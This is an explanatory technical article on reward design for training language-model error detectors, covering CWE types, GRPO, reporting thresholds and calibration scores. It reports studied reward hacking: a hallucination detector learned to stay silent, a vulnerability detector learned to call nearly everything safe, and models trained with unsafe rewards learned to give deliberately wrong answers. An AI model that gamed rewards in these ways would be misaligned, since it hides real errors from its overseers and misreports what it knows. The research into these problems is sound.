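# Partial-credit rewards for training error detectors

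## What an error detector is asked to do and how it is rewarded

An error detector is a model that reads an item, such as a code change, a mathematical proof or a document summary, and reports any errors in it. Developers increasingly train language models to do this by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a scoring rule (the reward) assigns the answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

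An error detector's answer is harder to score than the answer to an exam question with one numerical solution, because it can be partly right. The detector might find one of two errors, or point at the faulty line but name the wrong fault. Whoever designs the reward has to decide in advance what such answers are worth. A binary correctness reward gives one value to a fully correct answer and another to every other answer. A graded reward also has values in between.

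### What detectors read and report

The inputs and outputs of error detectors differ a good deal between fields. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) train a model to find security flaws in C and C++ code. The model reads one function and the definitions it depends on (types, macros, global variables, and the other functions it calls). This input averages about 2,200 tokens (word fragments). The model then writes an analysis that gives a verdict and, if it finds a flaw, names the type.

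*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof verifier that reads a problem, a proof and a marking rubric. The verifier lists the issues it finds and gives the proof a mark: 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but the proof has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if the proof is fatally flawed. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for hallucinations, which are claims in a model's text that its source document does not support. The detector reads the source and the text and returns the unsupported passages. Each passage is a span, a stretch of text marked as containing an error, with a start and an end position.

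Error detectors can also help train other models, which is why Shao and colleagues built their proof verifier. The usual reward for mathematics compares a final answer with the known one, but most proofs have no final number to compare, and wrong reasoning can still produce a right number. So they used the verifier's score as the reward for a model that writes proofs. They needed a separate verifier because the proof writer, when it had to produce a proof and assess it in one go, tended to rate the proof as correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. In the last two rounds of training, labels from an automated pipeline of repeated verifier checks replaced the human experts' labels entirely.

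In an arrangement like that, the verifier's errors affect what the proof writer learns. The proof writer isn't trained to stop leaving the kinds of gaps the verifier overlooks, and it learns to avoid sound arguments that the verifier wrongly flags. A detector that reviews another model's code for a human supervisor can fail in the same two ways, by missing bugs or by raising false alarms that waste the supervisor's time.

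### Compound errors and hard ones

A compound error is either two or more errors in one item, or one error that arises only when several parts act together. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has clear examples of both. It is a public list, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware vulnerable.

MITRE's *CWE-476*, the entry for NULL pointer dereferences, includes a short C function that looks up a host name from an internet address. The lookup returns NULL, a pointer to nothing, when the address does not resolve, and the function uses the result without checking it. The function also copies the host name into a 64-character buffer without checking the name's length. A programmer could fix either error without fixing the other.

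MITRE's *CWE Glossary* uses the term "composite" for an error that requires several weaknesses at once. One example is symlink following, in which an attacker plants a link that makes a program open the wrong file. The attack works only if the file name is predictable, the permissions are loose and there is a race condition (a gap in time that the attacker can exploit). A detector that reports only the loose permissions is correct about them but hasn't found the error. CWE also has chains, in which one weakness creates the conditions for the next. For example, a program miscalculates how much memory it needs, allocates too little, and later writes past the end.

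An error is hard for a given model to detect if few or none of the model's sampled answers report it. Some errors are hard to detect for general reasons. MITRE notes that NULL dereferences often result from rare error conditions and race conditions, which are the most likely to escape testing. Other errors are hard because the reader needs specific knowledge to spot them. Li and colleagues discuss a flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2024-46769, in which the code stores the result of a string-building function without checking it. The line looks correct unless the reader knows that the function allocates memory internally and returns NULL when the allocation fails.

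Errors like this were very hard for the models that Li and colleagues tested, most of them from 2025. Their test set pairs each flawed function with its patched version, and a model succeeds on a pair only if it identifies the flaw in one and recognises that the other doesn't have it. Qwen3-4B, the small model they started from, succeeded on 7.45% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the much larger models in their comparison, succeeded on 22.5%.

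### A code change with two errors

The following C function allocates a table of records. It has a missing null check and an integer overflow.

```c
record *load_table(uint32_t count) {   /* count is at least 1 */
    uint32_t bytes = count * 16u;      /* 16 bytes per record */
    record *table = malloc(bytes);
    table[0].id = FIRST_ID;
    return table;
}
```

The overflow is on line 2. A 32-bit unsigned integer holds values up to 4,294,967,295, and larger results wrap around, starting again from zero. If `count` is 268,435,457, the true product is 4,294,967,312 and the stored value is 16. The program then allocates room for one record, but the calling code treats the buffer as if it had room for 268 million. MITRE's *CWE-190*, the entry for integer overflow, reproduces code from OpenSSH 3.3 with the same kind of bug, where a large enough count turns the requested allocation into zero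 bytes.

The missing null check affects line 4. `malloc` returns NULL if it cannot allocate the memory, and line 4 writes through the pointer anyway, which usually crashes the program. A patched `load_table` would reject counts that are too large and test `table` before using it. That version is a clean item, so a good detector should report nothing in it.

### Naming the type of an error

Before a scorer can mark a type as wrong, it needs a list of types. In the security work this is CWE, which holds 956 weaknesses as of version 5.0, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). CWE arranges them in a hierarchy with four levels of abstraction:

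| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A mistake in the most abstract terms | Incorrect Calculation (CWE-682) |
| Class | Still abstract, usually independent of any language or technology | Improper Check for Unusual or Exceptional Conditions (CWE-754) |
| Base | Specific enough to suggest how to find and prevent it | Integer Overflow (CWE-190), NULL Pointer Dereference (CWE-476) |
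| Variant | Tied to a certain product, language or technology | Memory Allocation with Excessive Size Value (CWE-789) |

Both errors in `load_table` are base entries, which is the right level for a label. MITRE's *2025 key insights* recommends base and variant entries for recording a vulnerability's root cause and describes pillars as rarely useful for this.

The hierarchy is uneven, which matters when a reward depends on it. CWE-190 sits directly under a pillar, with no class in between. CWE-476 has two parents, the class CWE-754 and the pillar CWE-710, "Improper Adherence to Coding Standards". In one of their rewards, Li and colleagues accept a predicted type if it is a direct parent or child of the labelled one, since requiring an exact match would punish reasonable answers. Read literally, their rule gives full marks to a detector that calls the missing null check a failure to adhere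 to coding standards, which could describe almost any bug. But it penalizes a detector that answers "Unchecked Return Value" (CWE-252), which is what the programmer did wrong, because CWE lists CWE-252 as something that can lead to a NULL dereference, not as a parent or child of CWE-476.

### What each answer earns

The table below lists possible detector reports about `load_table` and the reward for each. The graded values are illustrative. On a flawed item, each real error is worth an equal share of 1, and a finding in the right place with the wrong type earns half that share. Each false positive (a reported error that is not there) subtracts 0.25, but the total cannot fall below zero. On a clean item, an empty report earns 1 and any other report earns 0.

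| Version | The detector reports | Outcome | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Missing null check and integer overflow | All errors found | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | Missing null check only | Some errors found | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flawed | Line 2 only, as a buffer overflow | Right place, wrong type | 0 | 0.25 |
| Flawed | Both errors, plus a memory leak | All found, with a false positive | 0 | 0.75 |
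| Flawed | Nothing | Miss | 0 | 0 |
| Patched | Nothing | Clean item correctly cleared | 1 | 1 |
| Patched | A memory leak | False positive | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five answers to the flawed version get zero under the binary reward, including one that found everything but also reported a mistake that wasn't there. The graded column separates them, but choosing its scores requires settling questions that have no obvious answer, such as whether an invented memory leak should lower the score by 0.25 or 0.5, and whether "buffer overflow" on line 2 is half right because the mistake eventually leads to one.

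Researchers have answered such questions in different ways. Li and colleagues use +1 and −1 for their binary rewards, and also try a graded reward that weights the flaw's type at 0.4, its location at 0.2 and the quality of the explanation at 0.4. Shao and colleagues reward their proof verifier with 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's mark and s is a human expert's. The verifier therefore gets 0.5 for calling a 0.5 proof perfect and 0 for calling a fatally flawed proof perfect. This formula does not score the verifier's written list of issues.

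### Precision, recall, F1 and overlap

Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the detector reports. A detector that reports only the null check in `load_table` has a precision of 1/1 = 1 and a recall of 1/2 = 0.5. One that reports both real errors and a nonexistent memory leak has a precision of 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and a recall of 2/2 = 1.

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

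$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The null-check-only answer has an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67, and the answer with the imaginary leak has an F1 score of 2 × 0.67 × 1 / 1.67 ≈ 0.8. Some designers use F1 directly as a graded reward, and these two answers would then earn a little more than in the table above.

Faults in the labels affect all of these figures. Li and colleagues know from each patch that one flaw was present before it and absent after, but they cannot rule out other flaws in the same code. If their detector reports a different flaw in a patched function, they count the function as correctly cleared. They acknowledge that this makes their precision an upper bound.

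A detector that reports spans can also get an error's location partly right. Su and colleagues handle this by counting characters. Suppose an unsupported claim occupies characters 101 to 150 of a summary (50 characters) and the detector marks characters 121 to 180 (60 characters). The two spans share 30 characters, so precision is 30/60 = 0.5, recall is 30/50 = 0.6, and F1 is about 0.55. Another common measure is intersection over union, the number of shared characters divided by the number covered by either span. Here the union is 50 + 60 − 30 = 80 characters, so intersection over union is 30/80 = 0.375. Intersection over union is never higher than F1 on the same pair of spans, so a designer who sets a pass mark has to specify the measure.

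Clean items need their own rule, because when an item has no errors and the detector reports none, precision and recall are both 0/0. Su and colleagues, who use span F1 as their reward, set it to 1 in that case.

### From a score to a changed model

A reward is a number attached to an answer. Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train on that reward, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model (the critic) to estimate an answer's expected score. GRPO drops the critic and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same item.

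One round on the flawed `load_table` goes as follows. The model first samples a group of answers, say four. One reports both errors, one reports only the null check, one reports only the overflow, and one reports nothing. The scorer then applies the graded reward, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Next, the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

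$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The algorithm then updates the model to make answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push an answer's probability too far from its old value in one update.

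Under the binary reward, the same four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the advantages are +1.73 for the complete answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The update therefore discourages an answer that found one real error as much as the answer that found none. The graded reward left the probability of the half-right answers roughly unchanged.

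Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged, so the +1 and −1 used by Li and colleagues train a model in the same way as 1 and 0 would. The division also makes the effect of partial credit depend on the spread of the group's scores. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that item in that round, whether the answers are all perfect or all bad.

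The advantage also applies to the answer as a whole. If a report describes the overflow correctly and then invents a memory leak, the update makes both passages more likely or both less likely. Only comparison across many groups can separate the correct passage from the invented one.

Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains the model on a correct answer for each item, making that answer more probable word by word. It never scores the model's own answers, so it needs no reward and no decision about partial credit, but it also gives the model no direct signal about its own mistakes. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a detector with supervised training alone got 14.95% of the flawed-and-patched pairs right, compared with 21.08% when GRPO followed.

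## When a detector should speak up: false positives, misses and clean verdicts

A detector either reports an error in an item or clears the item, usually on inconclusive evidence. Training moves it towards the choice that has received more reward, on average, on similar items. The rewards a designer sets for catches, false alarms and clean verdicts therefore determine how probable an error must be before the detector reports it, even if the designer never chose a threshold.

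### The reporting threshold

Suppose an item contains at most one error. Let p be the probability that it contains one, given what the detector can work out from the item, and let q be the probability that the detector names the right type if there is an error. The reward has three adjustable values: w is the credit for flagging a real error but naming the wrong type, c is the penalty for a false positive, and k is the reward for correctly clearing a clean item.

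| | Error present (probability p) | Item clean (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1 if the type is right, w if it is wrong | −c |
| Clear | 0 | k |

Flagging earns p[q + (1 − q)w] − (1 − p)c on average, and clearing earns (1 − p)k. Setting the first greater than the second and solving for p gives the reporting threshold:

$$p > \frac{c + k}{c + k + q + (1-q)w}$$

Suppose the detector names the right type 40% of the time (q = 0.4), false positives carry no penalty (c = 0) and a correct clean verdict scores 1 (k = 1). If the reward depends only on the verdict, a wrong type scores as much as a right one, so w = 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong type gets no credit, w = 0 and the threshold is 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71. If a wrong type gets half credit, as in the graded reward for `load_table`, w = 0.5 and the threshold is 1/1.7 ≈ 0.59.

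Under the strict version, the detector can learn to clear an item that is more likely flawed than not. If an item has a 60% chance of being flawed, and the detector has a 40% chance of naming the type correctly when it is (q = 0.4), flagging the item earns 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on average and clearing it earns 0.4. A rule meant to make the detector name types accurately therefore also teaches it to withhold real errors when it is unsure of their type. The effect shrinks as the detector gets better at naming types. If q rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the strict threshold for flagging falls from 0.71 to 0.56.

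The false-positive penalty c and the clean reward k appear in the formula only as the sum c + k. Setting k = 1 and c = 0 gives the same threshold as k = 0 and c = 1, because a detector that flags a clean item loses the k it would have received for not flagging it. If both are zero, the threshold is also zero, and the detector should flag everything.

### False alarms and misses as costs

This threshold is a special case of a result from cost-sensitive classification, the study of decisions in which some mistakes cost more than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table with one cost for each combination of predicted and true class. The best prediction is the one with the lowest expected cost, which need not be the most probable class. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. With two classes, the threshold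 is

$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP} - C_{TN}}{C_{FP} - C_{TN} + C_{FN} - C_{TP}}$$

where the subscripts stand for false positives, true negatives (clean items cleared), false negatives (misses) and true positives. A reward is a negative cost, so the detector's values are C_FP = c, C_TN = −k, C_FN = 0 and C_TP = −[q + (1 − q)w]. Substituting them gives the formula above.

Elkan also recommends measuring every outcome in such a table as a gain or loss from one fixed starting point. He criticizes the cost table of a public dataset of German loan applicants, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal.

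For a code reviewer, the natural baseline is having no detector. Compared with that, missing an error or clearing a clean item changes nothing, so k is 0. A correct finding is a gain, and a false alarm wastes the reviewer's time, so c is positive. The common choice of k = 1 and c = 0 leads to the same decisions as k = 0 and c = 1, so it treats one false alarm as wasting as much as one fully correct finding saves. That penalty is high if a reviewer can dismiss a bad comment in a minute.

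A designer can also move the threshold without touching the reward, by changing the mix of training data. Elkan proves that to turn a threshold of p₀ into a threshold of p*, the number of clean (negative) examples should be multiplied by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} \cdot \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For the strict reward above, p₀ is 0.71. A threshold of 0.5 requires a multiplier of 1 × 0.286/0.714 = 0.4, so the designer would keep 40% of the clean items. In theory, keeping them all and cutting k from 1 to 0.4 has the same effect.

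### When ignoring the item pays

A lazy strategy is a fixed way of answering that ignores the item. The two obvious ones are to clear every item and to flag every item with the most common error type. The reward for each depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that are flawed.

Suppose the commonest type accounts for 30% of errors, a wrong type earns half credit and false positives carry no penalty. For comparison, take a working detector that flags 60% of flawed items and 10% of clean ones, and names the right type in 40% of its correct flags. The average rewards per item are:

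| Strategy | 10% flawed, k = 1 | 10% flawed, k = 0 | 50% flawed, k = 1 | 50% flawed, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clear | **0.90** | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always flag the commonest type | 0.065 | **0.065** | 0.325 | **0.325** |
| Working detector | 0.852 | 0.042 | **0.66** | 0.21 |

The working detector wins in only one of the four columns. With k = 0, staying silent never earns more than flagging, so flagging everything wins at both base rates. With k = 1, the result depends on the base rate. If 100 of 1,000 items are flawed, the working detector raises 60 correct flags and 90 false ones, so a flag is right 40% of the time. This is below the 59% threshold for this reward, so the detector would earn more by flagging nothing. If 500 of the 1,000 items are flawed, it raises 300 correct flags and 50 false ones, so a flag is right 86% of the time and is worth raising.

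For this detector, the full range of c + k in which neither lazy strategy scores best is about 0.26 × o to 4.2 × o, where o is the number of flawed items per clean item. That is 0.03 to 0.47 when 10% of items are flawed, and 0.26 to 4.2 when 50% are. A sum of 0.4 works for both, while k = 1 works only for the balanced data.

Unlike the detector in the table, a real one has stronger evidence about some items than others. Under a reward that favours silence, it can keep reporting the errors it has most evidence for and drop the rest. But if it clears every item in every sampled answer, GRPO cannot train it to report errors again, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, and identical answers get the same reward.

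Older methods have the same problem. Elkan notes that C4.5, a standard algorithm for building decision trees, often prunes its tree to a single node when all classes but one are rare. The tree then puts every example in the common class. A later section on wrong-type credit describes a language-model vulnerability detector that learned to call nearly everything safe.

### A hallucination detector that drifted towards silence

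The clearest measured case is the hallucination detector of Su and colleagues. Its reward is the span F1 of its markings, except that an empty report on a clean text receives k = 1. With k = 0, every answer to a clean text would have received 0, so the reward would not have discouraged the detector from marking spans in clean texts.

Setting the score for an empty list on a clean text to 1 creates a different imbalance, because full marks are harder to earn on a flawed text. There the detector has to find the right passages and get their boundaries right, and small placement errors lower the score sharply. If its markings earn an average F1 of v on flawed texts, it should mark something only when the probability that the text is flawed is at least 1/(1 + v). For a detector that averages 0.3, that threshold is about 77%.

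Su and colleagues trained on RAGTruth, a collection of texts by language models in which human annotators marked unsupported passages. It covers three tasks: summarising documents, answering questions from retrieved passages, and writing descriptions from structured data such as a restaurant's listing. About 31% of the training summaries, 32% of the answers and 69% of the descriptions are flawed. They gave the flawed texts extra weight so that flawed and unflawed texts counted equally overall, so a general shortage of flawed examples does not explain their results.

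Su and colleagues first looked at the advantages GRPO would give answers from an untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On all three tasks, answers that reported no hallucination received higher advantages on average than answers that reported one, even for the descriptions, most of which are flawed. During training with GRPO, precision stayed high while recall gradually fell. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its reward by a shortcut that doesn't improve detection.

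Lowering the reward for a correct empty report, the obvious remedy, has no effect under GRPO. Suppose four sampled answers to a clean text include three empty reports and one false alarm. With k = 1, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +0.58 for each empty report and −1.73 for the false alarm. With k = 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, but the advantages are the same because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The reporting threshold assumes that training maximises average reward, and GRPO departs from that assumption. On clean items with only two possible rewards, the size of c + k makes no difference unless it is zero.

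Su and colleagues therefore applied their correction after the division. Class-Aware Policy Optimization, as they call it, multiplies every advantage on a clean text by a factor α, which they set to 0.5 after trying values on a validation set. Halving the advantages on clean texts has roughly the same effect on an update as halving the number of clean texts, so the correction is close to Elkan's rebalancing. They call the complete method, with the span reward and the correction, RL4HS.

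They also tried removing the division and scaling the reward for a correct empty report by a factor γ, which then serves the same purpose as k. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three tasks.

| Training method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.1 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| GRPO | 54.2 | 64.9 | 47.3 |
| GRPO, clean-text advantages halved (RL4HS) | 55.9 | 62.9 | 51.2 |
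| No division, γ = 1 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 45.8 |
| No division, γ = 0.5 | 54.7 | 62.2 | 49.4 |
| No division, γ = 0.1 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 52.3 |

The correction raised recall by about four points and lowered precision by two. Most of the gain in F1 came from the descriptions, where F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4, far more than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3). On question answering it rose from 55.0 to 56.4, less than the standard deviations of 2.4 and 4.4, and on summaries it fell from 51.2 to 50.9. The drift that the correction addresses was only partial. The GRPO model that Su and colleagues kept, the checkpoint that did best on validation data, found about as much of the hallucinated text as the supervised model, with much better precision.

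The last three rows match the threshold formula's prediction. As the reward for a correct empty report falls from 1 to 0.1, recall rises from 45.8 to 52.3 and precision drops. Su and colleagues write the opposite, that a higher γ increases recall, and conclude that rescaling the reward cannot fix the problem. Their results are more favourable to rescaling, since with γ = 0.5 the simple version slightly outscores GRPO and comes within 1.2 points of the class-aware correction. In the γ = 1 row, recall was no better without the division, so the division does not cause the bias towards silence. It does, however, prevent a designer from correcting that bias through the reward.

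Among general-purpose models with no training on this task, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3 (all from 2025) flagged too much, while most others flagged too little. GPT-5 had a recall of 71.2 but a precision of only 30.0, whereas QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, had a precision of 53.3 and a recall of 9.0. The best of these models, o3, had an average F1 of 51.2. The larger, 14-billion-parameter version of RL4HS scored 58.3, compared with 55.4 for supervised fine-tuning at the same size. There is no GRPO run without the correction at that size, so these figures don't show how much the correction contributed.

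### Paying extra for the rare verdict

Su and colleagues reduced the weight of clean items. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, instead increased the reward for catching errors, using data with far fewer errors. Their detector takes a question, supporting documents and an answer. For each sentence of the answer, it first predicts whether the sentence is faithful (agrees with the documents) and then, after a reasoning step, whether it is correct. The two can differ because a document may be wrong or misleading. The questions came from Tencent's search engine, and human annotators labelled about 93,000 sentences, of which 86.86% were correct.

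A detector that called every sentence correct would therefore be right 87% of the time and useless. A reward of 1 for each right verdict has a threshold of 0.5, and with only 13% of sentences incorrect, the evidence against a sentence has to be strong to get past it. Ma and colleagues compared four versions of the detector:

- **SFT** had supervised fine-tuning only.
- **RL-C** added GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts.
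- **RL-CF** also rewarded correct judgements of faithfulness, at half the weight.
- **RL-CF+** added a bonus for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one.

Only RL-CF+ beat the supervised version on both measures, which were F1 on the incorrect sentences and how often the detector picked out the worst of several answers to a question. RL-CF beat it only on the second measure, and RL-C did worse on both. During training, F1 on incorrect sentences kept rising for RL-CF+ but steadily fell for the two versions without the bonus, so reinforcement learning with a plain correctness reward was making the detector worse at finding errors.

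A bonus e and a penalty d change the threshold for flagging a sentence from 1/2 to 1/(2 + e + d). If both were 1, the detector would flag any sentence with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. GRPO's division could also be less likely to cancel the bonus here than in the hallucination work. An answer contains about eleven sentences on average, so a single group of samples can include verdicts on both correct and incorrect sentences, and the relative size of their rewards still matters.

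The improvement was small. F1 on incorrect sentences rose from 0.338 after supervised training to 0.345 with RL-CF+, and the rate of picking the worst answer rose from 0.364 to 0.369. Ma and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between runs. F1 on correct sentences barely changed (0.9240 to 0.9237), so the bonus did not cause a large increase in false alarms. Because RL-CF+ adds the bonus and the penalty together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Ma and colleagues attribute the failure of the plain reward partly to the imbalance in the data and partly to the task. They think the task leaves reinforcement learning little room to discover new lines of reasoning, so it overfits instead.

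### Asking for a probability

All of these remedies build one threshold into the detector during training. If its users later want fewer false alarms, or the share of flawed items changes, the developer must retrain it. Elkan himself recommends leaving the training data as they are, having the classifier estimate probabilities, and computing the decision from those. A detector would then report, for example, "70% likely to contain an error" and let the user decide what to do.

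Unlike a bare verdict of "flawed", a probability also carries enough information to correct for a change in the base rate. Suppose a detector trained on data that were half flawed gives a code change an 80% chance of being flawed, which is odds of 4 to 1. In a codebase where only 10% of changes are flawed, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this change fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Elkan proves the general formula, which assumes that flawed items look the same in both settings and that clean items do too.

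The reward then has to make it worthwhile to report the true probability. A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability x once the outcome a is known, with a = 1 if the error was there and a = 0 if it wasn't. The rule is proper if stating the true probability p gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, which as a reward is −(x − a)². Its expected value is

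$$-p(1-x)^2 - (1-p)x^2 = -(x-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on x, so the detector can only affect the first, which is largest when x = p. If the true probability is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns −0.24 on average, while stating 1 earns −0.4 and stating 0 earns −0.6.

Many natural-looking rewards lack this property. With the linear reward 1 − |x − a|, the expected value at p = 0.6 is 0.4 + 0.2x, which is highest at x = 1. The detector would learn to round every probability to 0 or 1. Shao and colleagues gave their proof verifier a reward of this form, 1 − |s′ − s|. A verifier that assigns a proof a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed receives an average reward of 0.6 for giving full marks and 0.5 for giving the middle mark. That may be acceptable for marking proofs, but the marks can't be read as reliable statements of the verifier's uncertainty.

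Proper scoring rules can be built from rewards with different reporting thresholds. Suppose a quiz gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Putting k = 0, c = t/(1 − t) and full credit for any correct flag into the threshold formula gives a threshold of exactly t. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging such quizzes over every t from 0 to 1, with a positive weight on each, produces a reward that is highest in expectation when the stated confidence is honest. Stating a confidence of x is like answering every quiz with a threshold below x and abstaining from the rest. With weights of 2(1 − t), the total is 1 − (1 − x)² for a correct answer and −x² for a wrong one. This equals 1 point for being correct minus the Brier score, the squared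 difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong).

### Deliberately wrong answers

A detector that gives only the probability of a flaw could train on the Brier score alone. Most detectors also choose what to claim, such as the flaw's type or line, and attach their confidence to that claim, which lets them exploit the score. A detector that honestly reports the probability p that its claim is correct earns −p(1 − p) on average, which reaches its maximum of 0 when p is either 0 or 1. A detector that is unsure whether line 2 of `load_table` has an integer overflow could therefore get the maximum score by instead reporting a flaw that is certainly not there, with a confidence of zero.

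*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that the combined reward closes this loophole. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports that confidence honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability truthfully. Some other proper scoring rules don't close the loophole. The logarithmic score, for example, gives ln x for a correct answer and ln(1 − x) for a wrong one, where x is the stated confidence, and it has no lower limit. With 1 added for correctness, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at near-zero confidence scores about 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever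 the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Tan and colleagues give a general test for whether a pair of reward functions is safe, and show that the weight on the Brier term must not exceed the reward for correctness. They also report that, on ordinary datasets, models trained with unsafe rewards learned to answer some questions wrongly on purpose, while models trained with safe rewards resisted this.

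The safe reward needs one more adjustment when applied to a list of findings. If each finding earns p² on average, adding another never lowers the expected total, however unlikely the finding is, so the detector has a reason to pad its report. Subtracting a fixed amount for each finding would prevent this. If that amount is 0.25, a finding raises the expected total only when p² is above 0.25, so the detector should report only errors that are more likely than not. The deduction again sets a reporting threshold, but users could still apply a stricter one using the stated probabilities.

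### Calibration rewards compared with binary rewards

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a binary correctness reward and, separately, with their combined reward. They ran one set of experiments on mathematics problems and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. For HotpotQA, they removed some of the relevant passages to make the answers to many questions uncertain.

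| Measure | Binary reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics, calibration error | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other datasets (after HotpotQA training), accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other datasets, calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On the six datasets that the model had not trained on, the original model had a calibration error of 0.40. The binary reward increased that error, while the combined reward reduced it to 0.21. That is still a large error, and a detector used on an unfamiliar codebase could be similarly miscalibrated.

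Part of the gap could come from practice, because the binary-reward model never stated a confidence during training, only in testing. Damani and colleagues also checked whether the combined-reward model did better because it spent more words reasoning about its uncertainty. Prompting the binary-reward model to do the same reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the combined-reward model had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning. A second model, trained separately to predict whether the binary-reward model's answers were right, had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, nearly as good as the combined-reward model with its reasoning, and matched it on mathematics. But training and running two large models is expensive.

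Reinforcement learning isn't always necessary for this. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) covers models that assign a probability to each option in a short fixed list and choose one, which is how a detector with a set list of error types could work. It describes an open implementation that samples one option and gives a reward of 1 minus the option's probability if the option is right, and the negative of that probability if it is wrong. On average, this moves the model in the same direction as training directly on the Brier score. When the correct labels are available, the paper uses direct training, which reaches the same result without the randomness of sampling. It predicts that a plain reward of 1 or 0 would produce overconfidence, consistent with Damani and colleagues' measurements.

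These experiments had models answer questions, and none trained an error detector. The mathematics still applies, because "this function contains an integer overflow" is a claim that is either right or wrong. But the labels may be less reliable. HotpotQA has a known answer for every question, while a function labeled clean may contain a flaw that nobody has found. A detector trained on such labels would learn the probability that someone recorded an error, which is lower than the probability that there is one.

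## Credit for finding some of several errors

The reporting threshold from the previous section applies to items with at most one error. `load_table` has two, so the reward has to compare the set of errors the detector reports with the set of actual errors. Researchers use several formulas for this, and the choice affects what the detector learns to report. A detector that is unsure what is wrong with an item does best to report nothing under one formula and a long list of possible errors under another.

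### Five formulas

Let m be the number of real errors, n the number of reported errors, and h the number of hits (reported errors that are real). Let L be the number of error types on the detector's list, which is 12 here. The table shows scores for a report on `load_table` that contains only the missing null check, one of the two real errors, so m = 2, n = 1 and h = 1.

| Rule | Formula | Null check only | Empty report |
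|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if h = m = n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-label credit | 1 − (m + n − 2h)/L | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Recall | h/m | 0.5 | 0 |
| F1 | 2h/(m + n) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Matched overlap | (total overlap of matched spans)/m | 0.5 | 0 |

Exact match applies the binary correctness reward to sets, giving full credit if the predicted set of error types is identical to the true set and none otherwise. Per-label credit treats each error type on the list as a separate yes-or-no question and gives the share answered correctly. In statistics, the share answered wrongly is called the Hamming loss, and the loss corresponding to exact match is called the subset 0/1 loss.

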